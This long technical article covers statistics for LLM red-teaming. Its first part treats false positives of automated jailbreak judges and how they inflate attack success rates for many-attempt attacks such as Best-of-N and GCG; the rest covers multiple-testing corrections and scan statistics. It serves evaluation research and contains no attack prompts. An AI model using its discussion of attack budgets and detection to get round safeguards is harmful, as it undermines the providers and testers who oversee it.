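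| JailbreakBench | JailMeter-Eva | 11.7% | 75% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

The two judges with the fewest false alarms are of little use because they miss more than nine in ten real failures. Among the remaining judges, JADES has the best balance and the lowest false-positive rate in both of Mu's comparisons, but 50 independent attempts would still produce a false success for most goals. Mu points out that JADES and JailbreakQR come from the same work, so they may share assumptions about what counts as a jailbreak. JailMeter-Eva contains no refusals, so it is harder to judge than the responses most targets give. Both datasets are in English and contain only a few hundred responses.

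A judge's false-positive rate also depends on the kind of harmless responses it scores. Davis and colleagues sorted responses from a third benchmark, SORRY-Bench, into categories of 34 responses each. The Gemma judge flagged 13 of the generic refusals and none of the incoherent responses, while the refusal-phrase rule flagged two of the refusals and every incoherent response. The phrase rule would therefore rate an attack that makes the target produce gibberish as highly successful, even though the Gemma judge would rate it a complete failure.

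The choice of judge can greatly change published success rates. For one attack on a small Qwen model, Davis and colleagues got a success rate of 6% with the Qwen judge and 88% with the Gemma judge. Each figure comes from only 50 goals and a separate run of the attack, so the final verdicts may not account for all of the difference. Beyer and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the same 5.3 million responses to two widely used judges. The success rates still differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models.

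Davis and colleagues propose a judge that infers which request a response would answer and compares it with the real request. This judge narrowed the gap for that attack from 82 points to 12. They describe it as deliberately conservative, but it flagged 9% to 11% of the harmless StrongREJECT responses, far more than the Qwen and Ministral judges did with the simple question.

### What a single flagged response is worth

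The probability that a flagged response is a real failure is the judge's precision, which can be low even when false alarms are rare. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of causing a real failure, and the judge flags every real failure but also 1% of harmless responses. Flagged harmless responses then outnumber real failures by about ten to one, so a flagged response has only about a 9% chance of being a real failure.

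*A Coin Flip for Safety* measured precision by having people label only responses that a first automated judge had flagged. In one comparison, a Best-of-N attack had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the rates were multiplied by precision. The attack could make up to 10,000 attempts per request, so it had by far the most opportunities to benefit from judge errors.

Nobody labelled the responses that the first judge considered harmless, so that judge's false-positive rate can't be calculated from the data. The other four judges performed close to chance, but they were tested on responses the first judge had flagged, which are harder than average to classify. The paper's counts of harmful and harmless responses also contradict its percentages, so the overall precision is uncertain.

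Multiplying by precision also gives only the share of goals for which the first flagged response is a real failure, which can be much lower than the share for which the target fails at least once. In the invented example above, with 392 attempts per goal, the judge flags at least one response for 99% of goals. Multiplying by the 9% precision gives 9%, but the target fails at least once for 32% of goals. A tester who stops at the first flag will miss the real failures for most of that 32%.

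The study recommends collecting several flagged responses per goal, because the chance that at least one was flagged correctly grows with their number. This works well when the judge's errors are scattered, but if the judge misreads everything the target writes about one request, ten flagged responses are no better than one.

### Building a fair baseline

For the judge-error null, a fair baseline gives the judge as many responses per goal as the attack did. That number doesn't depend on how much computation the attack used. By default, GCG needs about 256,000 forward passes through the model for each request, but if the tester samples only one final response, the judge has only one chance to err. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at equal budgets or equal success rates, and they note that the appropriate budget depends on the attacker. For instance, sampling large numbers of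 cheap prompts may save money, but a provider can more easily spot many near-identical requests.

The baseline must also select responses in the same way as the attack. When a scoring model picks one of 392 responses for the judge, the judge evaluates only that response. If the scorer's ratings were unrelated to the judge's errors, a false success would be no more likely than with one attempt. But Huang and colleagues trained their scorer in the same way as their judge, on different data from the same distribution. When Chouldechova and colleagues used the judge itself to select the response, the success rate was only modestly higher, so selection by the scorer seems to have removed little of the advantage of many attempts.

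Using the same judge throughout is necessary, but its errors may still differ between targets and between methods. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also cite evidence that judges mistake some made-up content for real compliance, and suspect that attacks that add nonsense text produce more such content. They therefore ask researchers to report judge performance for each target and each jailbreak method, and to correct the success rates statistically where the errors differ.

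Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses by hand for every new attack or defence. This is enough to reveal a badly broken judge, but not to justify a large K. To keep the chance of a false success below 5% for a goal with 392 independent attempts, the false-positive rate must be at most about 1 in 7,600. If a hand check of 100 harmless responses finds no false positives, the true rate could still be nearly 3%.

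For large K, having people check the flagged responses is therefore usually easier than proving that the judge is accurate enough. Beyer and colleagues recommend human checks particularly for many-trial attacks, but add that human judges may also produce false positives. A harmful response that a person has confirmed is an existence proof and needs no correction for K.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define attack success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. Even with the original logs, an analyst can recompute a rate for a different K only if the tester recorded each attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because the logs they had were not detailed enough.

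## How does similarity between prompts change the chance level?

The 27% global p-value in the running example assumes that all 10,000 scores are independent, but real test sets contain many near-copies. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) turned the prompts of several benchmarks into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. It then computed the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for tight clusters. Every benchmark or benchmark category scored above 0.6, including HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Adversarial prompts also cluster because testers often develop the prompts in a category step by step around one known weakness.

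Prompts with similar wording tend to get similar scores, though not always. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) found that a model's results on different prompts are correlated, and that similar meaning and common failure points partly explain the correlation.

Correlation can also come from the way the test is run. A tester may wrap many requests in the same role-play template, or reuse one random seed, so that near-identical prompts get the same random draws. Testers also usually try different attack methods on the same goals. In the earlier example of ten methods and 100 goals, if judge errors were independent, the chance that at least one method reached a false success rate of 10% was 25%. If the judge made the same errors on the same goals for every method, all ten methods would have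 the same false success rate, and the chance would stay at 2.8%, as for a single method.

A second judge may share the first one's errors, as the earlier comparison of four judges suggested. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were substantially correlated when they answered multiple-choice questions and rated job applicants' résumés, especially among the more accurate models.

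### Sampling noise and shared tendencies

The target normally draws new random numbers for each response, so sampling randomness is independent between two fixed prompts, even if they differ by a single comma. Paraphrases of the same request share a tendency to score high or low. For a fixed list of prompts, these tendencies are constants, so the scores are independent but have different distributions. The scores become correlated when the tester treats the requests as a sample from a larger population, because drawing one request then partly determines the scores of all 20 of its paraphrases.

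Which correlation matters depends on the null hypothesis. In the running example, every response is equally harmless and only the judge's errors vary. If those errors are new each time the judge reads a response, the 27% chance level is correct even for near-identical paraphrases. If they depend on the subject, paraphrases of the same request share them. A tester can measure errors that vary between readings by scoring one response repeatedly, and errors that depend on the subject by scoring known harmless responses to many paraphrases of the same request.

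### The range of possible p-values

However the prompts' scores depend on each other, the global p-value of the 4.0 score is at most 32%, the union bound. It would be that high only if no two prompts could ever reach 4.0 in the same search. At the other extreme, if all 10,000 scores were always identical, the global p-value would equal the local one, 0.003%.

Because of this gap, the Bonferroni correction can miss real effects when tests overlap, as it did with the simulated brain recordings in *Extending effective multiplicity for independent designs in multichannel fNIRS studies*.

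Suppose the 500 families are independent of one another, but the scores within a family may depend on each other in any way. The chance that a family contains a score of 4.0 or higher is then at least p, the local p-value, and at most 20p. If the 20 paraphrases behave as one, there are 500 effective tests, and

global p-value = 1 − (1 − p)^500 ≈ 0.016

If the paraphrases are independent, the probability of a maximum of at least 4.0 arising by chance is 0.27, so the result is not significant at the 5% level. It would be significant if the paraphrases were similar enough to reduce the effective number of tests to about 1,620 or fewer, which is just over three per family.

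### Clusters of high scores

The extremal index, written θ, measures how far dependence shrinks a search. Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some variations on the extremal index*, give its defining approximation for a stationary sequence, one whose statistical behaviour stays the same along its length. At high levels u,

P(worst of N scores ≤ u) ≈ F(u)^(Nθ)

The worst score behaves like the worst of Nθ independent scores. To see where θ comes from, divide the scores into blocks and call a block a cluster if it contains at least one score above u. The average number of such scores in a cluster is

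mean cluster size = (block length × chance that one score exceeds u) / (chance that the block's worst score exceeds u)

The inverse of this ratio approaches θ as u rises, under conditions that limit dependence between distant scores. In one example, each value is the largest of three consecutive independent draws. One extreme draw therefore appears three times in a row, and θ is 1/3.

The families are natural blocks in the running example. If each family consists of exact duplicates, a high score always appears 20 times, so θ is 1/20 at every height and Nθ is 500. We can usually interpret 1/θ as the mean cluster size, but *On limiting cluster size distributions for processes of exceedances for stationary sequences* (2010) cites a counterexample.

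David Aldous's Poisson clumping heuristic reaches the same correction by counting. High scores come in clumps, and if the clumps are rare and nearly independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The average number of clumps is the average number of high scores divided by the mean clump size. In the form that *Introduction to Random Fields* (2020) gives for continuous surfaces, translated here to a list of prompts, the rule is

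P(no score reaches u) ≈ exp(−Np / mean clump size)

where p is the chance that one score reaches u. In *The Heuristic* (1989), Aldous calls his language "slightly abstract and more than slightly vague". It gives an approximation without an error limit.

Coin tosses show the size of the effect. Suppose someone looks for a run of at least 14 heads starting in the first 2,047 tosses of a fair coin. The expected number of positions where 14 straight heads begin is 0.125. If the positions were independent, the chance of finding at least one would be 11.7%. But a run of 15 heads contains two such positions, a run of 16 contains three, and so on, so they occur in clumps of 2 on average. The expected number of clumps is therefore 0.125 divided by 2, or about 0.063, which gives a chance of 6.1%, about half as large.

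### A model between duplicates and independence

Real paraphrases are probably somewhere between duplicates and independent prompts. A simple way to describe them is the one-factor normal model, which builds each score from two independent standard normal numbers:

score = √ρ × (number shared by the family) + √(1 − ρ) × (number unique to the prompt)

Each score is still standard normal, and two scores from the same family have correlation ρ. If the shared number is z, a score is at most u with probability Φ((u − √ρ z)/√(1 − ρ)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Given z, the 20 scores are independent, so this probability is raised to the 20th power. Averaging over z, whose density is φ(z), gives

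P(family's worst score ≤ u) = ∫ Φ((u − √ρ z)/√(1 − ρ))^20 φ(z) dz

Raising the result to the 500th power gives the probability for all 500 families. When ρ = 0, z drops out, leaving Φ(u)^10,000. As ρ approaches 1, the inner probability approaches 1 if z is below u and 0 if it is above, so the integral approaches Φ(u) and the probability for the full search approaches Φ(u)^500.

| Correlation within a family | Global p-value of a 4.0 | Effective number of tests |
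|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 9,000 |
| 0.8 | 15% | 5,200 |
| 0.9 | 9.7% | 3,200 |
| 0.95 | 6.4% | 2,100 |
| 0.99 | 3.2% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 500 |

A correlation of 0.5 barely changes the chance level, and the score of 4.0 becomes significant at the 5% level only when the correlation reaches about 0.97. This is because two normally distributed scores can be correlated and still rarely be extreme together. At a correlation of 0.5, a paraphrase has a 1.5% chance of exceeding 4.0 when another paraphrase from its family does.

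The same correlation matters far more for averages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for average scores on groups of related questions. These act as a "sliding scale" between treating each group as one observation and treating each question as one. With 20 paraphrases per family and a correlation of 0.5, the average of the 10,000 scores is only as precise as the average of about 950 independent scores. A tester who used 950 as the effective number of tests for the worst score would get a global p-value of 3% instead of the correct 25%.

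### Why the height of the score matters

In this model, θ changes with the score. At a correlation of 0.9, θ is 0.16 at a score of 2, 0.32 at 4 and 0.54 at 6, and it approaches 1 at higher scores.

Buriticá and colleagues note the classical result that, for stationary normal sequences, θ is 1 if the correlation between scores h places apart shrinks faster than 1/log h. Clustering then disappears among the highest scores. The subject goes back to Simeon Berman's *Limit Theorems for the Maximum Term in Stationary Sequences* (1964). According to *Almost sure maximum limit theorem*, Berman also showed that the usual Gumbel limit holds if the squared correlations have a finite sum. Scores from duplicate prompts still cluster, however high they are.

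The chance p that a single score exceeds the level can have to be very small before the limit is a good approximation. *Poisson Approximation and the Chen-Stein Method* (Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon, 1990) gives an upper bound on the chance that two normal scores with correlation ρ both exceed the level. The bound implies that, if one score exceeds the level, the chance that the other does too shrinks roughly like p^((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)). At a correlation of 0.9 the exponent is 1/19, so p must become about 500,000 times smaller to halve this chance.

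This can mislead anyone who estimates θ from data. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) describes a common estimator, the number of clusters divided by the number of scores above a threshold. The threshold has to be fairly low to give the tester enough clusters to count. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and the tester uses a threshold of 2. About 36 families will have scores above it, averaging 6.3 each, so the estimate of θ is 0.16. Using that estimate for the score of 4.0 gives a global p-value of 4.9%, but the correct value is 9.7%.

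Correlation alone does not determine θ either. Buriticá and colleagues consider a sequence in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus new noise. Neighbouring values have correlation 0.9 whether the noise is normal or follows a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom. But for the absolute values of the sequence, θ is 1 with normal noise and 0.34 with the heavy-tailed noise, because one huge shock keeps several later values high.

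Something similar could happen with a judge. Suppose its errors are almost always independent, but about once in 32,000 families it misreads the request and scores all 20 responses above 4.0. If scores above 4.0 arise only in this way, each score can still follow the standard normal distribution exactly. The correlation within families would be below 0.001, yet the global p-value would be 1.6%, the same as with duplicates. A tester who measures only ordinary correlation could not tell this judge from one with fully independent errors.

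### The Chen–Stein bound

The Chen–Stein method bounds the error of the Poisson approximation. Louis Chen adapted it in 1975 from Charles Stein's work on the normal distribution, and *Two Moments Suffice for Poisson Approximations* (Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon, 1989) gave it a form that is easy to apply. This form often requires only the chance that each prompt scores above u and the chance that both prompts in each pair do.

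The average number of prompts that score above u is λ, which is Np when all have the same chance p. The tester chooses a neighbourhood for each prompt, consisting of the prompt itself and the others on which its score may depend. Three quantities then measure the dependence:

- b₁ multiplies the chance that a prompt scores above u by the same chance for each member of its neighbourhood, including itself, and adds up the products for all prompts. It is small when neighbourhoods are small compared with the whole search.
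- b₂ adds up the chances that a prompt and another member of its neighbourhood both score above u.
- b₃ measures any remaining dependence on prompts outside the neighbourhood. It is zero if the neighbourhoods capture all the dependence.

*Coherence of high-dimensional random matrices in a Gaussian case* (2021) states a version of the bound directly for a maximum. With the slightly sharper constant of Arratia and colleagues, it is

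|P(worst score ≤ u) − e^(−λ)| ≤ (b₁ + b₂ + b₃) × (1 − e^(−λ))/λ

For the running example, λ is 0.317, so the approximation gives a global p-value of 27%. With each family as a neighbourhood, b₁ is 0.0002, b₃ is zero, and b₂ depends on the correlation in the one-factor model. At a correlation of 0.2, b₂ is 0.004, so the true global p-value is within 0.4 percentage points of 27%. At 0.5, b₂ is 0.093 and the limits widen to 19% and 35%; the true value is 25%. For exact duplicates, b₂ is 6, which is too large for the bound to give any information.

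The remedy, called declumping, is to count each clump once. For duplicates, the tester counts families instead of prompts. This gives 500 independent events, a λ of 0.0158 and a limit on the error of less than one in a million. In the coin example, Arratia and colleagues count a run of heads only if it follows a tail or starts at the first toss. With this rule, b₂ and b₃ are zero, and the 6.1% is correct to within 0.01 percentage points. *Rare subtree patterns in size-conditioned Bienaymé trees* (2026) combines the bound with declumping to count rare patterns in random trees.

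Neighbourhoods can cover more than one source of dependence. Suppose the tester wrote the paraphrases by applying the same 20 templates to all 500 requests. A prompt's neighbourhood then includes the other 19 prompts for its request and the other 499 that use its template, or 519 in total, counting the prompt itself. The larger neighbourhood raises b₁ only to 0.005, but b₂ could be large if a template strongly affects the judge.

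If the judge were stricter on the day of the test, all 10,000 scores would be related, so the dependence would not be limited to small neighbourhoods. The tester could instead calculate the global p-value for each level of strictness and average the results, as the one-factor model does for families.

### Effective-number formulas from genetics

Geneticists test hundreds of thousands of genetic variants for links to a disease, and many of these variants are correlated because people tend to inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together. To avoid a long simulation, geneticists often estimate the effective number of tests from the correlation matrix, which lists the correlation between each pair of tests. The formulas use the matrix's eigenvalues, which show how the variation is spread over independent directions. If k tests are uncorrelated, all k eigenvalues are 1, and if the tests are identical,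 one eigenvalue is k and the rest are 0.

*A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* sets out several of these formulas. One, by Cheverud and Nyholt, is

effective number = 1 + (k − 1)(1 − Var(λ)/k)

where λ now stands for the eigenvalues and Var(λ) is their variance. Another, by Li and Ji, adds up a contribution from each eigenvalue, namely its fractional part plus 1 if the eigenvalue is at least 1.

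Both formulas are exact for a single family when its prompts are fully independent or exact duplicates, but they can be quite inaccurate in between. For 20 paraphrases with correlation ρ, one eigenvalue is 1 + 19ρ and the other 19 are 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.9, the Cheverud–Nyholt formula gives 4.6 tests per family, or about 2,300 in all, and the Li–Ji formula gives three per family, or 1,500. The correct effective number of tests for a worst score of 4.0 is about 3,200. With the Li–Ji number, the tester would get a global p-value of 4.6% and wrongly call the 4.0 significant at the 5% level.

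The result of the Cheverud–Nyholt formula also depends on how the tester divides up the data. It correctly gives a total of 500 tests if the tester applies it to each family of exact duplicates separately, but about 9,980 if the tester applies it once to the full 10,000 × 10,000 matrix.

Neither formula takes the height of the score into account, although the effective number depends on it.

Results in genetics are mixed. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, found that an eigenvalue estimator by Patterson gave a number ten times too low. In *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies*, the Li–Ji formula and one by Li and colleagues agreed well with simulations. That study's tests combined variants within windows of the genome, and their correlations may be quite different from those between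 paraphrases.

A more reliable procedure is to find the significance threshold by a simulation that preserves the correlation, then calculate the effective number of tests from it. Dudbridge and Gusnanto repeatedly shuffled real data in a way that kept the correlation and estimated that a single variant needs a p-value of about 7.2 in 100 million for a global level of 5%. Dividing 5% by this threshold gives roughly 700,000 effective tests. *DisCo P-ad*, a method for studies of molecules in the body, uses the same division to define the gold standard against which it compares other estimators. Because the simulation has already supplied the threshold, the effective number is only a convenient way to describe the result. Dudbridge and Gusnanto called it "a useful heuristic" and its estimation an open problem.

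### Choosing families after seeing the scores

All these corrections except the union bound rely on how the tester describes the dependence between scores, so a tester can abuse them. Suppose the 10,000 scores are independent. A tester could sort them from lowest to highest and call each run of 20 a family. Scores within each family would then be almost equal, and the apparent correlation would be close to 1. The tester would claim 500 effective tests and a global p-value of 1.6%, when the correct figure is 27%.

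Testers can easily let the results influence how they group similar prompts. After seeing several high scores on chemistry questions, for example, a tester might decide to count all chemistry questions as one test. The reasoning may be sound, since a shared judge error could have caused the high scores. But if the tester tries several groupings and keeps the one with the lowest p-value, choosing the grouping is another search that needs its own correction.

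The tester should therefore define the families before scoring any responses, using only the prompts and the record of how they were written. The tester can also cluster embeddings automatically if the settings are fixed in advance, although similar embeddings do not prove that the judge's errors are shared.

In the running example, the tester defined the families beforehand but does not know how the judge's errors depend on each other within them. If the families are independent, the tester can safely report 27%, because dependence within families can raise the global p-value only negligibly above that. A tester who also doubts that the families are independent must use the union bound of 32%. To claim 1.6%, the tester would need evidence that paraphrases receive extreme scores together, and a few thousand ordinary scores are unlikely to include enough extreme ones to show this.

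## How is a scan over overlapping windows or a continuous setting corrected?

The families in the running example are separate groups of prompts, but some searches have no natural divisions. A tester may look for the stretch of a long conversation where the target behaves worst, or the sampling temperature at which it fails most often. Neighbouring stretches share most of their replies, and a temperature can take any value in a range, so the tester cannot correct for the search simply by counting the tests.

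### The fullest window on a line

A scan statistic is the largest value of a statistic computed over many overlapping windows or groups. In the 1960s the statistician Joseph Naus studied a simple case: if points fall at random on a line, how many will the fullest window of a fixed length contain?

Suppose the judge raises 20 false alarms at random times during a long session, and the tester slides a window across the record that covers one twentieth of the session. A window chosen in advance has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of containing six or more false alarms. The chance that at least one window does is about 3%, so the trial factor is about 90. Multiplying by 20, the number of windows that fit side by side, would correct too little. A union bound over all window positions gives no useful limit, because there are infinitely many of them.

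### Why a plain scan favours short windows

Suppose the tester holds a conversation of 1,000 turns. As in the running example, the null hypothesis is that every reply is harmless and the judge's scores are independent standard normal numbers. To look for a bad stretch of w replies, the tester adds the w scores and divides by √w. The result is also standard normal under the null hypothesis, but if the target is slightly worse throughout the stretch, the mean of the result grows in proportion to √w.

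The tester doesn't know how long a bad stretch might last, so a full scan of 1,000 replies tries every position and every length, or 500,500 windows. Walther (2022), in *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values*, explains why this needs a much smaller correction than 500,500 independent tests would. About n/w windows of length w fit side by side in n replies, and their scores are independent. The overlapping windows in between share most of their replies with these, so they raise the highest score comparatively little. The highest score among windows of length w should therefore be near √(2 log(n/w)), which is 3.7 for single replies and 2.1 for windows of 100.

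This rule is meant for very long sequences and is only approximate for 1,000 replies. At the scores that matter for significance, the 901 windows of 100 replies behave like roughly 80 independent tests, not ten, because each small shift of the window gives another chance to cross a high threshold.

A plain scan applies the same threshold to windows of every length. Walther and Perry (2020), in *Calibrating the scan statistic*, put this threshold at 4.14 for 1,000 observations at the 10% significance level. About 6,000 independent tests would require the same threshold. A Bonferroni correction for all 500,500 windows would raise it to 5.07.

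The short windows largely determine the threshold of 4.14, because the highest score in the scan usually comes from one of them. A tester who looked only at windows of 100 replies would need a score of about 3.0. The plain scan therefore requires an average score of 0.41 over 100 replies instead of 0.30, so it misses some long, mild deteriorations that the narrower search would find.

### Thresholds that depend on window size

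The natural remedy is to give longer windows a lower threshold. Lutz Dümbgen and Vladimir Spokoiny proposed in 2001 to subtract the typical maximum for each length before comparing windows, which leads to

threshold for length w = √(2 log(e × n/w)) + constant

where e is 2.718 and simulation supplies the constant. For very long sequences, this correction is the best possible: no test can detect weaker signals, even one that knows the length of the bad stretch in advance.

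With 1,000 replies, however, it raises the threshold for a single reply from 4.14 to 5.09. Long windows do benefit, since the formula gives 3.68 for windows of 100. The highest score among long windows varies more, so these windows determine the constant, which makes the threshold for short windows higher than they need. Walther and Perry calculate that the loss for single replies is as large as if the sequence had been between 10 and 100 times longer. The method is therefore a poor choice for a tester who mainly fears one very harmful reply.

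The theory of long sequences could not have revealed the problem. Walther and Perry prove that, for short signals, a threshold that detects reliably in the limit would still do so if one added 100 to it. They therefore measured how large a rise each method detects in sequences of realistic length, and tested three compromises:

- The Sharpnack–Arias-Castro calibration multiplies n/w in the formula by (1 + log w)². This raises the thresholds for long windows a little and allows the constant to fall.
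- The blocked scan groups windows whose lengths are within a factor of two of each other. The group with the shortest windows gets the largest share of the permitted error rate, the next group half as much, the next a third, and so on. Simulation then finds each group's threshold.
- The Bonferroni scan divides the error rate in the same way but tries far fewer windows. In a sequence of 10,000 replies, for example, windows of 64 to 127 replies start and end only at every 19th reply. The number of windows is then roughly proportional to n instead of n², and the union bound is no longer hopelessly strict.

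The table converts their results for 10,000 observations into the smallest steady rise in the average score that each method detects 80% of the time, at a significance level of 10%.

| Method | Rise in a single reply | Rise over 100 replies | Rise over 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scan | 5.4 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Dümbgen–Spokoiny | 6.1 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Sharpnack–Arias-Castro | 5.4 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
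| Bonferroni scan | 5.7 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The Sharpnack–Arias-Castro calibration has almost as much power as the plain scan to detect single replies, and more power to detect long stretches. The Bonferroni scan is slightly less powerful, but it is a sensible default for a red team because the union bound guarantees its error rate and it needs no simulation if the tester knows the null distribution of each window's score.

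These formulas assume normal tails. If the judge gives only verdicts of harmful or harmless, Walther recommends computing a log-likelihood ratio for each window, which compares how well a raised failure rate and the usual rate fit the verdicts. The square root of twice this ratio has tails close enough to normal for the same thresholds to work well.

### Fitting the tail of overlapping windows

False alarms may also be more common in some parts of a conversation than in others, for example if the judge has trouble with long contexts. A scan that assumes an even rate would then find a cluster wherever the judge is least reliable. Geneticists have a similar problem when they look for duplicated stretches of DNA in tumours, because sequencing machines read some parts of the genome more often than others.

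Duwage and Wu (2026), in *Scan Statistics for Nonhomogeneous Poisson Processes with Extreme-Value Calibration*, use a control sample of normal tissue to correct for an uneven background rate. They stretch and compress the line until the control points are evenly spread, apply the same transformation to the tumour sample, and count the tumour points in a sliding window. They prove that, under the null hypothesis and for suitably small windows, the distribution of the highest count approaches a Gumbel distribution raised to the power of the extremal index, which accounts for the overlap between windows. A program estimates the index and the shape of the tail in a single pass over the data. In red-teaming, the control could be the times when the judge flags a reference model.

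They tested the method on simulated samples of 5,000 points. It was accurate for windows expected to contain 25 or 50 points on average, but gave slightly too many false positives for windows of 250. A permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the labels "tumour" and "control", kept the false positive rate close to the intended 5% at all three sizes.

The permutation test therefore seems safer when it is feasible. The extreme-value method also estimates the extremal index at a fairly low threshold, one exceeded by the top 1% of windows, and the previous section showed that such estimates can be misleading at higher levels. In the tests of detection power, the window was always exactly as long as the planted cluster, an advantage a real tester would not have.

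### Counting upward crossings

For a continuous setting such as temperature, physicists have a method that avoids listing the tests. At each value of the setting, the analyst computes a statistic q, which measures how much better the data fit a bump at that value than no bump. If the height of the bump is the only fitted quantity, q is the square of a standard normal score under the null hypothesis, so it has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A q of 16 corresponds to a score of 4 or −4. The analyst reports the highest q across all values of the setting.

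Simulating the whole search would give the global p-value, but Gross and Vitells estimate that a five-sigma result would take about ten million simulations. They instead use a bound that Robert Davies published in 1987. For one degree of freedom it is

P(max q > c) ≤ P(χ² > c) + N(c₀) × exp(−(c − c₀)/2)

Here c is the highest value observed. P(χ² > c) is the local p-value at any one setting. N(c₀) is the average number of times that q rises through a low level c₀ in a search under the null hypothesis. The exponential factor converts this number into the average number of upward crossings of c.

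The bound holds because the curve can exceed c only if it starts above c or later rises through c. The first term covers the first case. For the second, the chance of at least one crossing is never more than the average number of crossings. The two are nearly equal when crossings are rare, so the bound is tightest for the high scores that matter most.

The exponential factor comes from the normal density. The crossing rate at any level is the density of the score at that level multiplied by the average upward slope there. For a smooth normal process with constant variance, that average does not depend on the level, so the rate is proportional to the density, and therefore to e^(−c/2).

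The analyst therefore only has to count crossings at a low level, where almost every simulation has several. Suppose a tester scans a range of temperatures and finds an average of 5 upward crossings of c₀ = 0.5 in simulations of judge noise. The highest q in the real data is 16. Then

- the local p-value, P(χ² > 16), is 0.000063;
- the crossing term is 5 × exp(−7.75), or 0.00215;
- the global p-value is at most their sum, about 0.0022, and the trial factor is about 35.

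A tester interested only in high scores can halve both p-values, and the trial factor stays the same. The global p-value for a score of 4.0 is then 0.0011. The same score could easily occur by chance among 10,000 independent prompts, but it is unlikely to in this scan, which amounts to far fewer tests.

The trial factor also grows with the score. In this example it is about 27 for a score of 3 and 43 for a score of 5. Gross and Vitells show that for a high score Z, it is close to 1 + 1.25 × R × Z, where R is the effective number of independent regions in the range, here 6.4. The factor is larger than R because the scan also picks the most favourable point within each region.

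They tested the bound on an artificial search for a particle. Just 100 simulations gave an average of 4.34 ± 0.11 crossings, and the resulting p-values for high scores agreed very well with those from about a million full simulations. Ananiev and Read (2022) repeated the count with a million simulations in *Gaussian Process-based calculation of look-elsewhere trials factor* and got 4.31.

For the ATLAS result on the Higgs boson, the trial factor of about 100 mentioned earlier reduced the significance from 5.9 to 5.1 standard deviations. The search covered masses from 110 to 600 gigaelectronvolts, the unit physicists use for particle masses. By the linear formula, a factor of 100 at 5.9 standard deviations corresponds to about 13 effective regions. Grosso and colleagues stress that this number depends on the width of the bump the analyst fits, not on the width of the bins. A broad bump makes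 neighbouring masses hard to tell apart, so the range contains fewer separate regions to search.

The method has two limits. It can be very conservative for modest scores. In the temperature example, the bound is 91% for a score of 2 and above 100% for a score of 1. It also needs a fine grid, because the count misses any rise and fall of the curve between two grid points. Ananiev and Read found that the count starts to come out too low when the grid spacing exceeds about a third of the distance over which scores stay correlated, which makes the global p-value too small. They propose estimating the correlations between grid points from a small set of specially constructed datasets, then drawing many random curves with those correlations. This takes little computation and also works for modest scores.

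Davies also found an approximation that requires no simulations. Grosso and colleagues give it for a curve of normal scores with maximum M:

global p-value ≈ P(Z > M) + V × exp(−M²/2)/√(8π)

where Z is a standard normal score and V is the total distance the observed curve travels up and down across the range. If V is 20 and M is 4, the global p-value is about 0.0014. This could suit a red team that cannot afford many repeat searches. A real peak increases V, since the curve has to climb it and come down again, but that only makes the result more cautious.

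### When the union bound is tighter

The crossing method does not always improve on Bonferroni. In *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, Araz and Spannowsky (2026) apply it to scores from machine-learning models that flag unusual particle collisions. They convert each score into a local p-value by ranking it among scores from known background data, a technique called conformal prediction. They then count the unusual events in each window and scan the windows for an excess.

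Their made-up example has 60 windows, with a signal planted in one. The highest window score is 3.28, with a local p-value of about 0.0005. In background simulations, the score rises above 0.5 about 12 times on average. The crossing bound then gives a global p-value of about 0.06, a trial factor of about 125. The union bound over the 60 windows is tighter here, at 60 × 0.0005, or 0.03, because its trial factor cannot exceed 60.

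The crossing bound is looser because it assumes a smooth curve that continues between the windows, so it allows for peaks where no score is computed. The actual curve is hardly smooth. Sixty independent scores would cross 0.5 upwards about 12.6 times on average, close to the 12 in the simulations. For independent scores, upward crossings of 3.28 are only about half as frequent as the exponential factor implies.

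Araz and Spannowsky report that 2,000 background simulations agree with the crossing bound. But if each of the 60 windows has a local p-value of 0.0005, the true global p-value cannot be 0.06, because the union bound limits it to 0.03. A global p-value of 0.06 requires an average local p-value of at least 0.001, so the stated local p-value is probably too small. One possible reason is that the p-values within a window share a calibration sample, which makes the counts vary more than the simple binomial formula assumes. Araz and Spannowsky describe this effect and correct for it in their later analysis of public data.

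A tester can calculate both bounds and use the smaller one, provided the local p-value is correct. In the temperature example, the crossing bound's factor is 35 and the union bound's factor is the number of temperatures, so the union bound is smaller for a grid of fewer than 35 temperatures. With 200 temperatures, the crossing bound is much smaller.

### What could a red team scan?

These methods could apply to sampling temperature, the number of turns before a harmful request, and the position of a request in a long document, because each has a natural order. Window scans need little beyond that order, but the crossing method also needs a smooth curve, which an ordered setting does not guarantee.

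In particle physics the curve is smooth because the fits at neighbouring masses use many of the same collisions. If a tester draws fresh responses at each of 20 temperatures, the judge's errors at one temperature may be unrelated to those at the next. If they are, the scan consists of 20 independent tests, and the exact formula 1 − (1 − p)^20 gives the global p-value.

To get a smooth curve, the tester could send each prompt at a random temperature, then average the scores around each candidate temperature, using weights that fall off gradually. A window with sharp edges is unsuitable because its average jumps whenever a response enters or leaves, and the number of crossings keeps growing as the tester adds responses and refines the grid.

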